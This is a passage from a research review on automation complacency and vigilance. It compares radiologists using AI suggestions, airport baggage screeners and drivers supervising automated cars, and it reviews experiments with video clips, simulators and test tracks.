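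A larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how quickly a good record can influence people. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These errors were explicit wrong answers rather than missing alerts, so the results combine the effect of trust with the influence of a specific suggestion.

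People do not always defer to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI as if it came from a person. But scepticism also led second readers to dismiss a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

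These studies deliberately include many AI errors. The AI in Taib and colleagues' test missed 14 of 40 cancers, so a reader who relied on it would be wrong far more often than one who relied on a more accurate system. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. An aid can therefore reduce misses overall while increasing them in the cases where it fails.

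### The 1993 complacency experiment

Mammograms and bags arrive one at a time, and the person checking them must give an answer for each. Supervising a car is more like the task in an earlier experiment, in which people could neglect a machine for minutes while doing something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, describe that experiment as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

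Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They performed a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

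After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability changed.

The other tasks seem to have drawn people's attention away from a routine that appeared to need little supervision. The timing resembles a vigilance decrement, but if people had simply become bored or tired of watching, they should also have done badly when monitoring was their only task, and they did not.

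Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant level was low for some people, so the experiment does not show that complacency simply increases with reliability. Perhaps changes in performance reminded people that the automation could fail. A machine that fails once a year gives hardly any such reminders, but an experimenter could not study failures that rare in four half-hour sessions.

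### When checking less is reasonable

Calling these people complacent implies that they should have checked the machine more. But a person with three tasks can do that only by taking time from the other two, and checking a machine that is nearly always right usually finds no error. To show that someone checked too little, a researcher needs to know how much checking would have been best. A missed failure doesn't show this, because even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures.

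Signal detection theory makes the objection more precise. If the machine has a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, its silence multiplies the odds against a target by (1 − F)/(1 − H). A person with sensitivity d′ should then make their criterion stricter by:

ln[(1 − F)/(1 − H)] / d′

After an alarm, the odds against a target are multiplied by F/H instead, and the criterion should become more lenient by ln(H/F)/d′. The table applies this to an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5, whose best criterion would be zero without a detector. It assumes that the observer's errors are independent of the detector's.

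| Detector | Targets missed after an alarm | Targets missed after silence | Targets missed overall | Harmless items reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11% | 11% |
| 75% hits, 9% false alarms | 2% | 23% | 7% | 7% |
| 98% hits, 9% false alarms | 1% | 61% | 3% | 4% |

With the best detector, the ideal observer misses 61% of the targets that the detector misses, compared with 11% of all targets when working alone, but misses and false alarms both become less common overall. A researcher who looked only at the detector's misses would conclude that the observer relied far too heavily on it, although the observer was making the best possible use of it.

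Ignoring alarms can be defended in a similar way. If three-quarters of alarms are false and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to require more evidence before accepting an alarm. But treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm would be hard to justify when the target is a bomb, so the defence is weak for screeners who dismiss half of the real alarms. It is more plausible for a driver who ignores a lane warning on an empty road.

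Several experiments help to distinguish sensible from careless reliance on detectors. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared people who saw the computer's cues together with the mammogram with people who searched first and saw the cues afterwards. An ideal observer would do equally well either way, because the information is the same. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. Seeing the cues from the start therefore made people perform worse, and a sensible change of criterion cannot explain why. People who saw the cues from the start might still have decided that the extra effort was not worthwhile, especially in an experiment with no real patients.

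Eye tracking can show whether people search less or demand more evidence before reporting a target. For cancers that the AI had missed, readers in Taib and colleagues' study made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This suggests that they searched less actively with AI, but the difference is small compared with the fall in their hit rate from 71% to 39%, so some of that fall probably came from how they judged what they saw.

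The 1993 experiment also provides some evidence against a purely rational explanation. People have good reason to keep checking a routine that is consistently unreliable, yet detection was poorer when reliability stayed constant. A more convincing test would compare how often people looked at the routine's display with how often they should have looked, given its failure rate and the demands of the other tasks.

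The stakes also matter. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people comparing faces did much worse when an AI gave them wrong predictions, but the paper notes that mistakes had no consequences for the participants. People may agree with a machine more readily in such a study than at work. A driver supervising an automated vehicle has much more to lose, although months without a failure may make the danger seem remote.

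### An ignored warning and a silent car

A driver may ignore a collision warning because the last twenty were false. If the car drifts out of its lane without a warning, the driver has no signal to respond to. Fewer false alarms could make drivers respond better to warnings, but would not make it easier to notice a failure that triggers no warning. If the manufacturer reduced false alarms by making the system less ready to warn, such failures would become more common.

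The findings on screeners who dismissed real alarms are therefore most relevant to how drivers respond to warnings. The 1993 experiment and the work on targets that a detector missed are closer to the situation of a driver watching a car that has steered correctly for months. An experiment with drivers needs to record responses to warnings separately from responses to failures that come without a warning, because a driver who reacts promptly to every warning may still not be watching the road when there is none.

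## How the checkpoint and the driver's seat differ as tasks

The argument behind the comparison between screeners and drivers is that people who monitor something uneventful for a long time miss rare targets. Supervising an automated car is monitoring of this kind, so drivers will miss some of the car's failures.

The weakest part of the comparison is the claim that supervising an automated car is the same kind of monitoring as airport screening. The two jobs are similar enough to make the claim plausible, but their differences could make the driver's task harder or easier.

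### The argument in print

People often make this argument, in several forms. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, gave an audience in Las Vegas a 20-second version of Mackworth's clock test. He asked them to clap whenever the hand jumped, and estimated that only about half did so at first. According to the transcript, Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), he then asked how they would do over two hours, and whether they would stay ready to take over from a Level 2 car.

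*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) introduces a simulator experiment by saying that working with an automated car "has the classic hallmarks of a vigilance task". In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation, says more bluntly of backup drivers that "humans are terrible at vigilance". In *Death By Uber 3*, Green applies the argument to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and quotes the accident investigators' view that "we are notoriously poor monitors".

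These versions rely on different effects. Pratt and the simulator researchers had the vigilance decrement in mind. So did Corcoran, McGehee and Noonan. In *A temporal analysis of safety drivers taking back control* (2019), they calculated that Waymo's safety drivers typically went 150 to 250 hours without a takeover request in 2018, and suggested that the drivers' vigilance might decline. But a gap that long spans many shifts, so it shows that the events were rare, not that anyone's detection fell during a shift.

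Koopman's argument rests mainly on automation complacency. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at each one. But if it has stopped at 999 in a row, Koopman doubts that anyone will be ready when it fails to stop at the next.

Research on the low-prevalence effect explicitly links driving with baggage screening. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) likens road hazards to weapons in luggage, but warns that results from still images may not apply to a moving road scene. The participants were also looking for hazards, not for mistakes by a car, so the evidence supports only part of the comparison between screeners and drivers of automated vehicles.

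### The driving instructor

Comparing safety drivers to driving instructors is more encouraging than comparing them to airport screeners. Instructors supervise unreliable drivers on public roads, often with a brake pedal of their own, and most people accept the risk. The 2018 essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* describes the safety driver as very much like an instructor. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self Driving* (2019) applies the comparison to ordinary owners, treating the car as a learner and half a million Tesla drivers as its instructors.

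Supervising an automated car is most like instructing a learner when the car drives badly. Learners make mistakes often and everyone expects them to, so an instructor's targets are common. As the car improves, supervising it becomes less like instructing. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* acknowledges this and suggests there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make people complacent but still needs supervision. Ordinary cruise control avoids the problem because the driver has to adjust something every few miles.

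The essay's reasoning amounts to multiplying the car's failure rate by the share of failures the supervisor misses, which gives the rate of uncorrected failures. Suppose a car needs help every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses one failure in 1,000. One failure per million miles then goes uncorrected. If the car improves until it needs help only every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor now misses one failure in 100, the rate is still one per million miles. If the supervisor's miss rate rose any further, the improved car would be more dangerous than the original.

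*Safety Drivers for Robocars* also argues that the errors of car and supervisor may partly offset each other, because people watch more carefully in complicated traffic, where the car is more likely to fail. That is plausible for a busy junction, but there is no such offset when the car fails somewhere that looks easy.

### Rates per bag, per mile and per hour

Officers found 6,678 firearms at US checkpoints in 2024 (TSA, 2025), or 7.4 per million passengers (Wood, 2025). Passengers bring more than two items each on average, so the rate per bag is lower. Based on the TSA total of 2.1 billion carry-on bags, it is about 3.2 per million, or one in 314,000.

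The table compares this with some rates for driving. The conversions to hours assume that a screener reads seven images a minute, as in the European trial of long sessions, with one bag per image, and that a car averages 30 miles an hour.

| Event | Rate | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm found at a US checkpoint, 2024 | 3.2 per million bags | 750 hours of reading images |
| Intervention in an Uber test car | 1 per 13 miles | 26 minutes |
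| Takeover request in a Waymo test car, 2018 | 1 per 150–250 hours | 150–250 hours |
| Intervention in a Google/Waymo test car | 1 per 80,000 miles | 2,700 hours |
| Crash reported to police, human driver | 1 per 500,000 miles | 17,000 hours |
| Crash with an injury, human driver | 1 per 2 million miles | 67,000 hours |
| Fatal crash, human driver | 1 per 80 million miles | 2.7 million hours |

The Waymo figure in hours comes from Corcoran and colleagues. The rates per mile come from *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, which gives no sources for them, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude. Near-crash rates are harder to tabulate because they depend on how hard a driver must brake, or how small a gap must be, for an event to count.

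None of these rates is a true prevalence. The firearm rate counts only the firearms that officers found. If they caught four out of five, the real figure would be 4 per million bags. The intervention rate omits failures that drivers missed and includes precautions that proved unnecessary. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) reports that safety drivers typically intervene when a situation looks tricky to them, which doesn't necessarily mean that the car was about to make a mistake. Crashes happen after a hazard or a failure has gone uncorrected, so they are much rarer than the events a driver has to watch for.

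A rate per bag cannot be treated as a rate per hour either, because the prevalence of a driver's targets, like the false-alarm rate, depends on how the drive is divided. If a driver takes over once in 200 hours, takeovers are almost four times as frequent per hour as firearms are for the screener in the table. If the same driving is divided into ten-second stretches, there are about 14 takeovers per million stretches, which is still higher than the rate of firearms per bag. If it is divided into single seconds, there are 1.4 per million, less than half the firearm rate. Any comparison of how rare drivers' and screeners' targets are therefore has to specify the unit.

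How often people see a threat or failure, real or fictional, may matter more than how often real ones occur. In the European trial, about 2% of images contained a fictional threat, so a screener working at seven images a minute saw one roughly every seven minutes. Someone supervising a reliable car may go for months without seeing a failure of any kind. In this respect the driver's task should be harder, even if real failures are more frequent per hour than real guns.

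### A moving scene and little time to act

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that images in screening tasks, unlike the signals in older vigilance experiments, stay in view until the observer moves on. Driving is closer to those experiments because the road often allows only a brief glimpse of a changing scene, as *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) points out. Broadbent found that detection declined over a watch only when signals were brief, so the classic vigilance decrement may apply more to drivers than to screeners.

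The driver also needs part of the available time to respond. If a hazard is in view for four seconds and the driver needs two of them to brake or steer, only two seconds are left to notice it. An observer who spends a tenth of the watch in five-second lapses would be too late for about 6% of such hazards, compared with 2% if noticing them at any point in the four seconds were enough. Pratt described Level 2 drivers as having only "a second or two of warning", during which a car at 65 miles an hour covers 100 to 200 feet.

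For the same reason, airline pilots are a poor comparison for drivers, although they also supervise automation. Tesla has compared its Autopilot system with the systems that pilots use. Casner, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, objects in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* that "an airplane is eight miles high in the sky". A pilot at that height usually has time to work out what has gone wrong.

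Movement has advantages too. The driver can see and feel a car drifting out of its lane, and a lorry stopped ahead is easier to recognise than a gun under a laptop. Some failures also continue for a while, such as when a car follows the wrong speed limit for several miles. The driver should therefore recognise many targets more easily than a screener does, but have less time to do so.

A driver never finishes searching the road, so driving has no exact counterpart to ending a search early or habitually pressing the "no" key. This should spare drivers some of the misses that occur in baggage experiments. But a screener has to give an answer for every tray, whereas a driver can travel a long way without responding or looking at the road. The nearest equivalent to ending a search early is a long glance away from the road, which could have much worse consequences.

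### Checking a machine's work

Screeners back up software that detects explosives, but they still have to find guns and knives themselves. The driver of a Level 2 car backs up the automation for nearly everything. If traffic requires braking 30 times an hour and the car fails to brake on one in 10,000 of those occasions, the driver will have to brake for it about once every 333 hours, even though the road is as hazardous as it was without automation.

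A screener who sees a gun rejects the tray, but a driver who sees a stopped lorry has to judge whether the car has also detected it. The clearest evidence is whether the car slows down. Waiting for that evidence uses up the distance needed to stop, but a driver who never waits gains little from the automation.

Argo AI, which was developing self-driving technology for Ford, had what Axios calls a "no heroes" policy. Its president wanted safety drivers to step in before the car got too close to trouble. In signal detection terms, the company was asking for a lenient criterion. A lenient criterion produces more false alarms, but these do less harm in driving than in screening. A screener's false alarm requires a colleague to do a hand search and delays the queue, while an unnecessary takeover usually just interrupts automated driving for a few seconds, unless the driver brakes so hard that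 the car behind cannot stop. Because false alarms matter less, the driver's task should be easier, as long as the driver is watching the road.

The driver's task should be harder than the screener's, mainly because the car can fail without warning. Even a doubtful alarm directs a screener to a particular part of the image, but a driver gets no such help then.

### Feedback, training and motive

Screeners hear mostly about their false alarms, while drivers are more likely to find out about their misses. A driver who misses a failure can crash or get a fright within seconds, but one who takes over early seldom finds out whether the car would have coped. If people adjust their criterion to the errors they learn about, as Lyu and colleagues propose, drivers should become more willing to intervene.

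That advantage depends on failures happening often enough for the driver to learn from them. In a reliable car, usually nothing happens when the driver looks away, so the driver may learn that looking away is safe. In the most reliable cars, feedback is therefore likely to make the task harder.

Screeners also have an employer who trains them, tests them and moves them to another post after 20 or 30 minutes. Safety drivers have some of these protections. Axios reports that companies usually limited time in the driver's seat to about two hours, and that the driver and a colleague swapped places frequently. The National's *Robot cars spur new class of human driver* describes eight-hour shifts and says that training and practices varied widely between companies. Most companies had two people in the car, but Green notes that Uber had cut its crews from two to one before the fatal crash.

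Owners have none of this. A reviewer for InsideEVs found that a Tesla rarely made a mistake but still needed constant vigilance, which untrained drivers were not equipped to maintain. Owners also have less reason to watch than screeners do. A screener's job is to look for threats, whereas an owner has paid for some relief from driving. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that nobody would buy a partially automated car "just so they can monitor the automation". However, many trips are too short for vigilance to decline much, and most owners have years of practice at reading traffic, though not at reading the car.

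A screener has to allow for the possibility that someone has carefully hidden a weapon. Most people who bring a gun to a checkpoint are probably not attackers, and the TSA's public campaign about how to pack firearms suggests that it regards many of them as careless. The driver's task should be easier because nobody arranges a car's failures to escape the driver's notice, and pedestrians generally want drivers to see them.

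Drivers risk being hurt in a crash they fail to prevent, whereas a screener who misses a bomb is unlikely to be on the aircraft. That risk should help drivers stay alert, but how much it helps is doubtful. People driving ordinary cars risk their lives too, and some of them still look at their phones. Fear of a crash can also fade with each uneventful trip.

### What the differences predict

If supervising a car really resembles the monitoring tasks in the laboratory, and if these differences matter in the ways described, experiments and road data should show several things:

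- Drivers' detection should fall with time more steeply than screeners' does, mainly for hazards that leave only a few seconds to act. Much of the fall should appear as late responses rather than complete misses.
- Drivers should miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare, even in a short session and even though they cannot stop searching early.
- After equal time at the wheel, people whose car has never failed should respond worse to a silent failure than people whose car has failed recently. The difference should be greatest for whatever the car has always done well.
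- Drivers who respond promptly to warnings should still miss some failures that come without one.
- Trained safety drivers who work in pairs and intervene early should do better than owners driving alone.

If supervising a reliable automated car is instead like teaching a learner to drive, drivers should catch its thousandth error about as well as its tenth, however many miles separate the two.

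## Experiments with drivers: video clips, simulators and test tracks

Researchers have shown people clips from dashboard cameras, sat them in simulators and put them in cars on closed test tracks, because they cannot safely vary how often hazards occur on public roads or let a car fail there with an unsuspecting driver at the wheel. The clips mainly test the effect of rarity, and the simulators mainly test the effect of time on watch. The test-track experiments come closest to reproducing a silent failure, and some drivers in them made an error that neither rarity nor time on watch explains.

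### Rare hazards in video clips

Kosovicheva and colleagues recruited licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 online and showed them 333-millisecond clips of real road scenes. Some clips contained a hazard that called for an immediate response, such as a car braking suddenly or an animal in the road. These clips ended just before the driver of the car carrying the camera visibly reacted, because a swerve or sudden braking would have given the hazard away. After each clip, participants pressed one key if they had seen a hazard and another if they had not.

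The first four experiments had 16 participants each, and the fifth had 32. Each person did two sessions on different days, one with rarer hazards and one with more frequent hazards.

| Experiment | Missed when hazards were rarer | Missed when hazards were more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 39.7% (at 4% prevalence) | 18.2% (at 50%) |
| No feedback after clips | 26.6% (at 4%) | 23.6% (at 50%) |
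| Feedback only after a miss | 25.6% (at 4%) | 16.1% (at 50%) |
| Full feedback, with a chance to correct each answer | 34.1% (at 4%) | 18.0% (at 50%) |
| Full feedback, lower prevalence | 56.9% (at 1%) | 36.6% (at 10%) |

In the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards were rare, while d′ did not change significantly. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5 would have raised it by 1.27 if misses and false alarms were equally serious, so the participants raised it by about three-fifths as much. The low-prevalence effect therefore extends to moving scenes. It also occurs when every clip lasts the same time, so that nobody can stop searching early. Habitual key presses explain little of the effect, since people who could correct their answers still missed hazards much more often when hazards were rare.

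Before the fifth experiment, half of the participants read a warning that people often overlook rare events, with an instruction to look out for rare hazards. The warning made no significant difference. But each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so the warned group saw only 80 in total. The experiment could easily have failed to detect even a ten-percentage-point drop in misses.

The participants who received no feedback after each clip still knew roughly how common hazards would be, because the instructions for each session included this information. A similar announcement was enough to produce a large effect in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools among toys, but not in this experiment, so people do not always act on what they have only been told about prevalence.

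The experiment with feedback only after a miss is the most relevant to drivers, who are more likely to find out about their misses than about their false alarms. When hazards were common, participants who received this feedback missed fewer of them than those who received none (16.1% compared with 23.6%). When hazards were rare, the two groups did about equally well, probably because the feedback was rare too. The miss rates imply about 35 messages about missed hazards when hazards were common but only about five when they were rare. The groups were small, but the pattern fits the idea that drivers learn from failures only if they happen often enough.

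Kosovicheva and colleagues are less optimistic about the feedback drivers get. They think drivers often notice that they did not need to brake, and that these reminders of false alarms could make them slower to respond to real hazards.

### Dangerous hazards and rare vehicles

Drivers might miss only the minor rare hazards, such as a paper bag in the road, and still notice every serious one, such as a moose. To test this, Song and Wolfe reanalysed the clip experiments using danger ratings from 48 other drivers, who had scored every clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous).

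They worked out how dangerous a clip had to be before participants were as likely to call it a hazard as not. With full feedback, this threshold was 0.30 higher when hazards were rare. Without feedback it was 0.13 higher, which was still significant. In the original comparison, miss rates had also been higher when hazards were rare (26.6% compared with 23.6%), so withholding feedback probably weakens the effect without removing it.

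Rarity also affected the most dangerous quarter of the hazards. With full feedback, people missed 12 percentage points more of these when hazards were rare, compared with 32 points more of the least dangerous quarter. In the other four experiments, people also missed more of the most dangerous hazards when hazards were rare, but none of these differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence that rarity affects the most dangerous hazards therefore comes mainly from one group of 16 people.

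The difference was only six points for the most dangerous hazards when people could correct their answers, which suggests that slips caused some of these misses. As in the baggage experiments, people seem to notice a slip most easily when the target is obvious. Song and Wolfe point out, however, that a driver who presses the wrong pedal on the road may have no time to correct the mistake.

An earlier experiment, *Safety in numbers* (Beanland, Lenné and Underwood, 2014), tested the effect of rarity during continuous driving in a simulator. Drivers looked for buses and motorcycles as they drove. According to Bikesales, 40 adults took part. Half encountered many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half the reverse. Drivers detected each type of vehicle faster when it was common. Because motorcycles were rare for some drivers and common for others, their small size cannot explain the result.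 However, a bus in its own lane is not a hazard, and the drivers knew exactly which vehicles to look for.

The clips measure what people can recognise in a single glance, so their miss rates are not estimates for real roads. A hazard on the road usually stays in view for longer and becomes clearer as the car approaches, so a driver with a strict criterion may respond late rather than not at all. Drivers can also anticipate many hazards. Someone who notices a child near the kerb may slow down before the child moves.

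Other features of the task make it easier than driving. Even at 1% prevalence, participants saw five hazards in less than three minutes of road footage. They were looking at the screen whenever one appeared, and they only had to press a key. A driver supervising automation has to decide whether the car will deal with the hazard, and the clips cannot test that decision.

### Forty minutes in a simulated automated car

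Psychologists have studied driver vigilance for decades, but Cabrall (2016) found in a review that their tasks had little in common with those that produce the vigilance decrement. For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton designed a driving task much closer to the classic ones. People spent 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car, watching for hazards it might not detect. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and took longer to respond. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

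The team ran a second experiment, which Rice University (2019) announced as evidence that the difficulty of monitoring over time "extends to monitoring an automated car". Sixty licensed drivers, with an average age of about 20, watched a straight country road in fog while the simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour. They did not steer or brake, but had to press a button whenever a vehicle waiting at a junction stuck out about 15 inches into their lane. Each vehicle was visible for a third of a second.

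For some participants a vehicle appeared every two seconds, and for others every four. About 5% of the vehicles were hazards, so a hazard came every 38 or 75 seconds on average. Participants detected a significantly larger share of hazards in the first ten minutes than in each of the three later ten-minute periods, which did not differ reliably from one another. Between the first and last periods, detection fell by 20% in the most demanding condition and 6% in the least demanding.

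False alarms fell too, and the criterion became stricter. Some of this change may have been due to learning rather than fatigue. During practice, 10% of the vehicles were hazards and participants received feedback on every answer, so they may have expected more hazards than the main drive contained. Craig's theory would predict the same early drop in reports.

The researchers accepted that practice could have affected the criterion, but argued that it could not explain the fall in sensitivity. However, they measured sensitivity with A′, which McCarley's simulations showed can fall when only the criterion changes. The experiment is good evidence that people report fewer hazards as a drive goes on, but weaker evidence that they become less able to recognise them.

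### When the hazard stays in view

Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, used a similar task but kept each parked car in view for 3.5 seconds. Twenty-eight people drove on a dark simulated road for an hour manually and another hour with automation. Between 12% and 15% of the parked cars stuck out into the lane. The drivers' answers were about 99% correct in both conditions.

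The 99% figure may overstate how well participants detected hazards. If it includes the safely parked cars, they could have missed as many as one hazard in ten and still achieved that score. Even so, they performed very well for people who had been watching for an hour.

The contrast with the foggy road fits Broadbent's conclusion about brief signals. An observer who spends a tenth of the watch in five-second lapses would miss about 9% of vehicles visible for a third of a second, but only 3% of those visible for 3.5 seconds. Hazards were also more frequent in the 2025 experiment, which could have helped detection.

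Response times provided weak evidence that performance declined. People at first responded faster with automation than in manual driving, but after about 20 minutes they had slowed to about the same speed. The overall pattern was barely statistically significant, and the two conditions did not differ reliably in any ten-minute period.

### Automated and manual driving compared

Manual drivers also get tired, so a decline during automated driving does not mean that automation caused it. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, gave the same 40-minute task to people who steered and people who only supervised. According to Scanlon and colleagues' summary, detection fell in both groups, but only the supervising drivers raised more false alarms over time and became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles.

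Lapses of attention combined with guessing could explain this result, but a stricter criterion could not, since it would have reduced false alarms. Oddly, though, false alarms stayed level in the team's first experiment, fell in the second and rose in the third, with much the same task each time. The steeper decline under automation has some independent support from a 2023 study by Biondi's group with a similar result, which Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) cite in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*.

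The two kinds of driving differed in the decline in performance, but Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) note in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* that the 2024 comparison found no significant overall difference in hazard perception. They add that other simulator studies have found no major difference either. They also criticise the use of a button, because a driver who recognises a hazard still has to respond to it.

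In their own study, Lee and colleagues had 48 drivers brake or steer in a simulator that moved with the car. Each driver did four drives of about nine minutes through a simulated town, two manually and two with a Level 2 system and their hands off the wheel. The researchers told them that the system could not respond to hazards. About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across the driver's path. Half of these pedestrians and cars stopped before they got in the way.

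Eye tracking showed that drivers mostly looked at the hazards equally early in both modes. In the one case with a significant difference, they looked earlier with automation. But they acted later with it:

| Event | First action, manual | First action, automated |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses from the left | 0.6 seconds before the hazard developed | 0.4 seconds after |
| Pedestrian crosses from the right | As it developed | 0.7 seconds after |
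| Oncoming car turns across | 1.6 seconds before | 0.6 seconds before |

At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 28 to 46 feet during these delays. With automation, drivers were also less likely to react to a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb. If drivers were using a stricter criterion for intervening, we would expect both later action and fewer unnecessary reactions.

The instructions may have encouraged that criterion, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible. Manual drivers can slow down without breaking an instruction. The researchers also counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a reaction. Manual drivers may have made some of these movements just to stay in lane, so the true delay could be smaller. Time on watch is unlikely to explain the delay, because the drives were short.

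In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) studied a different kind of inattention, looking away from the road. Participants did a visual task for varying lengths of time and then saw a road scene that might contain a hazard. How long they had looked away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how fast. A hazard straight ahead seems to attract attention quickly once the driver looks up. The experiment could not show what happens if the driver does not look up in time.

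### Overload or underload

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton attribute the decline to overload, in line with the depletion theory. In their second experiment, participants detected fewer hazards when vehicles came every two seconds than when they came every four. Participants also did worse when vehicles appeared on either side of the road at random than when they alternated sides. They rated the mental demand, effort and frustration of the drive above the midpoint of the scale, and their distress increased.

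These results show that people missed more overall when the watch was harder. The theory also predicts that detection will fall faster during a harder watch, but the evidence for this is inconclusive. Detection fell most in the most demanding condition, but with only 15 people in each condition, the differences in decline were not significant. Workload ratings did not differ between the conditions either, so they are a poor guide to what, if anything, was overloading people.

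*Underload on the Road* and *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* point to underload instead, and the comparison with manual driving supports this explanation. A manual driver has to steer as well as watch for hazards, so a simple overload theory predicts a steeper decline during manual driving, but the 2024 experiment found a steeper decline under automation. Participants in Scanlon and colleagues' experiment rated the workload of automated driving lower than manual driving (7.0 versus 8.2 out of 20), yet under automation their eyelids drooped more and their brain activity showed more signs of fatigue.

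To study where drivers' spare attention goes, Eddine and colleagues had 27 participants drive past billboards showing well-known brands, for about ten minutes manually and ten minutes with automation. With the automation on, participants were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise the logos in a surprise test afterwards. This fits the idea that drivers are easier to distract when they have too little to do, though the experiment did not measure whether the distraction made anyone miss a hazard.

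In Greenlee's second experiment, participants' engagement fell significantly only when vehicles came every two seconds. According to the underload theory, people disengage because they have too little to do, so engagement should have fallen more when vehicles came half as often.

Steering may also protect manual drivers by forcing them to look at the road, since a driver who looks away while steering soon drifts out of the lane. Hatfield and Loeb's experiment showed that people detect more signals when they cannot look away. If this explains the steeper decline under automation, the freedom to look elsewhere matters more than the amount of work or the boredom.

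Underload seems the better explanation for most supervised driving, because a driver on a quiet motorway does not have to judge 15 or 30 vehicles a minute. Overload is more plausible in a busy city, where the driver has to check the car's response to many road users at once. The distinction matters in practice because an extra task might help an underloaded driver but would make things worse for an overloaded one.

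### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In all of these simulated drives, a potential hazard came every minute or so, far more often than a reliable car fails. *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, published in 2018 by Victor, Tivesten and their colleagues at Volvo Cars, describes test-track experiments that came closer to the conditions of driving a reliable car. The experiments tested what drivers do when a car that has driven almost perfectly for half an hour meets an obstacle.

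The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each participant's car steered itself and kept its distance behind another car at about 43 miles an hour. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car. The obstacle came fully into view about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it, although drivers could have glimpsed it on a bend some ten seconds earlier.

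In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Only one person began to steer before the car braked.

The other two experiments involved 76 people, and this time the car did not brake. The researchers explained to them in detail that they were responsible for intervening. Sixty of them also had half an hour of training, which covered the car's inability to detect objects on the road. The car reminded drivers to look at the road if they looked away for too long. Still, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. If they were a random sample of drivers, the true rate for all drivers in this situation would probably lie between 18% and 39%.

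Requiring people to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes among the 60 who had training. Nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel in the final seconds of the approach.

Victor and Tivesten emphasise that the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the obstacle. This is clearest in the second experiment, where all five drivers who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. In the third, about six of the 16 who crashed looked away during those seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle, so inattention probably contributed to some of the crashes. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), a later analysis of 54 of the drivers, also linked crashing with three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared.

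In interviews, most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others said they had thought the car was in control. Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their inaction to themselves. But one driver said they were about to steer but held back because they believed the car would steer around the bag.

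On the track, drivers had little time to wait for the car to react. A car braking hard from 43 miles an hour needs about 80 feet to stop, so the driver has to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before reaching the obstacle. If the obstacle comes into view three seconds away, the driver has 1.8 seconds to decide and move a foot to the pedal. A driver who waits one second for the car to react has 0.8 seconds left. The driver can start steering around the obstacle only slightly later.

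### A failure of expectation

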